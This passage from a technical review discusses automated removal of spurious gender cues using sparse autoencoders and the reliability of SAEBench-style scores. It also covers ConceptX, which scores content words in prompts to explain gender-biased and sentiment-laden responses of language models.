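### Removing cues without a human judge

Later studies automated SHIFT to compare sparse autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the person with a language model. It also tried a simpler rule, which trains a separate classifier to predict gender and switches off the features that affect it most. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses the simpler rule on the biographies and on Amazon reviews. The score is

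(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the repaired classifier is as accurate as one trained on balanced data. By this formula, Marks and colleagues' results without retraining come to 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma.

Automated removal has scored much lower on Pythia-70M. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) combined eight autoencoders and switched off the 20 features most associated with gender. Their best score was 0.066 for professors and nurses, and between 0.013 and 0.045 for three other pairs of occupations. If the classifier started at 61.9% accuracy and balanced training gave 93.0%, a score of 0.066 would raise accuracy by about two percentage points. The lower score doesn't show how much a human judge adds, because Marks and colleagues switched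 off 55 features across several layers, while Gadgil and colleagues switched off 20 at one layer.

Redundancy may also have limited the effect. When the eight autoencoders differed only in their random starting weights, the score for professors and nurses was 0.021, compared with 0.047 for a single large autoencoder. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the combined dictionary contained more than 20 similar gender features, so switching off 20 left others active. Correlated genes could replace one another in the breast-cancer lists for the same reason. The best score came from training the autoencoders in sequence, each on what the earlier ones failed to reconstruct, but its confidence interval overlaps that of the single large autoencoder.

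Training autoencoders on more relevant text may help. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used five biographies to retrieve similar passages from a general collection, then continued training the autoencoders on those passages. Accuracy in the worst group was 88.5%, compared with 76.0% for general autoencoders. Part of this gain may come from how the features were chosen. The specialised method chose them automatically, using balanced data, while the results reported for general autoencoders are identical to those of Marks and colleagues, who relied on human judgement.

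*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that the automated score is a poor guide to an autoencoder's quality. On one public autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, the average score was 0.174 with ten features turned off and 0.351 with 500 off. With 500 off, the score fell as autoencoders trained for longer, which would imply that training made them worse. With ten off, it fell for two of the four autoencoders in one comparison. On synthetic data with known features, autoencoders that recovered the true features better tended to get lower scores when many features were off.

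Chanin therefore advises against using the score to evaluate autoencoders. The score still measures whether a given removal made a specific classifier more accurate, which is what someone repairing that classifier wants to know.

### Scoring the meaningful words in a prompt

An explanation can also focus on meaning while still using the words of the input. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) presents ConceptX, which scores only a prompt's content words, such as nouns and verbs. It keeps random subsets of these words and either deletes the others or replaces them with neutral words or antonyms. Replacing a word keeps the sentence grammatical, which avoids some of the problems caused by leaving gaps unfamiliar to the model. To score a word, ConceptX measures how similar the model's responses are to a target, then subtracts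 the average similarity without the word from the average with it. The target can be the original response or an aspect such as "woman".

Amara and colleagues wrote 240 prompts designed to draw out gender stereotypes, each ending in "You are a woman" or "You are a man". They didn't test the biographies. On all three language models they tested, ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in over half the cases. TokenSHAP, which computes Shapley-style scores for all the tokens in a prompt, did so in under 10%.

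The comparison favours ConceptX because it ranks fewer words. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens, six of which are content words. A random ranking of all the tokens would place the gender word in the top two 10% of the time, while a random ranking of only the content words would do so 33% of the time. The test also assumes that the gender word influenced each response. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that not every response is strongly biased, so a low rank may sometimes be correct.

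They tested the scores in a sentiment experiment by removing the highest-scoring word from film reviews and measuring how much a separate classifier's sentiment probability changed.

| How the word was chosen | Gemma-3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.132 | 0.133 |
| TokenSHAP | 0.333 | 0.236 |
| Best version of ConceptX | 0.297 | 0.253 |
| By asking GPT-4o mini | 0.417 | 0.417 |

Amara and colleagues think TokenSHAP did better with Gemma because that model relies more on words like "not" and "without", which ConceptX ignores. Asking GPT-4o mini to name the responsible word worked better than either method. However, the separate classifier measured how much a word mattered to the review's sentiment, so GPT-4o mini could have done well from the review alone, without any information about what Gemma or Mistral had used.
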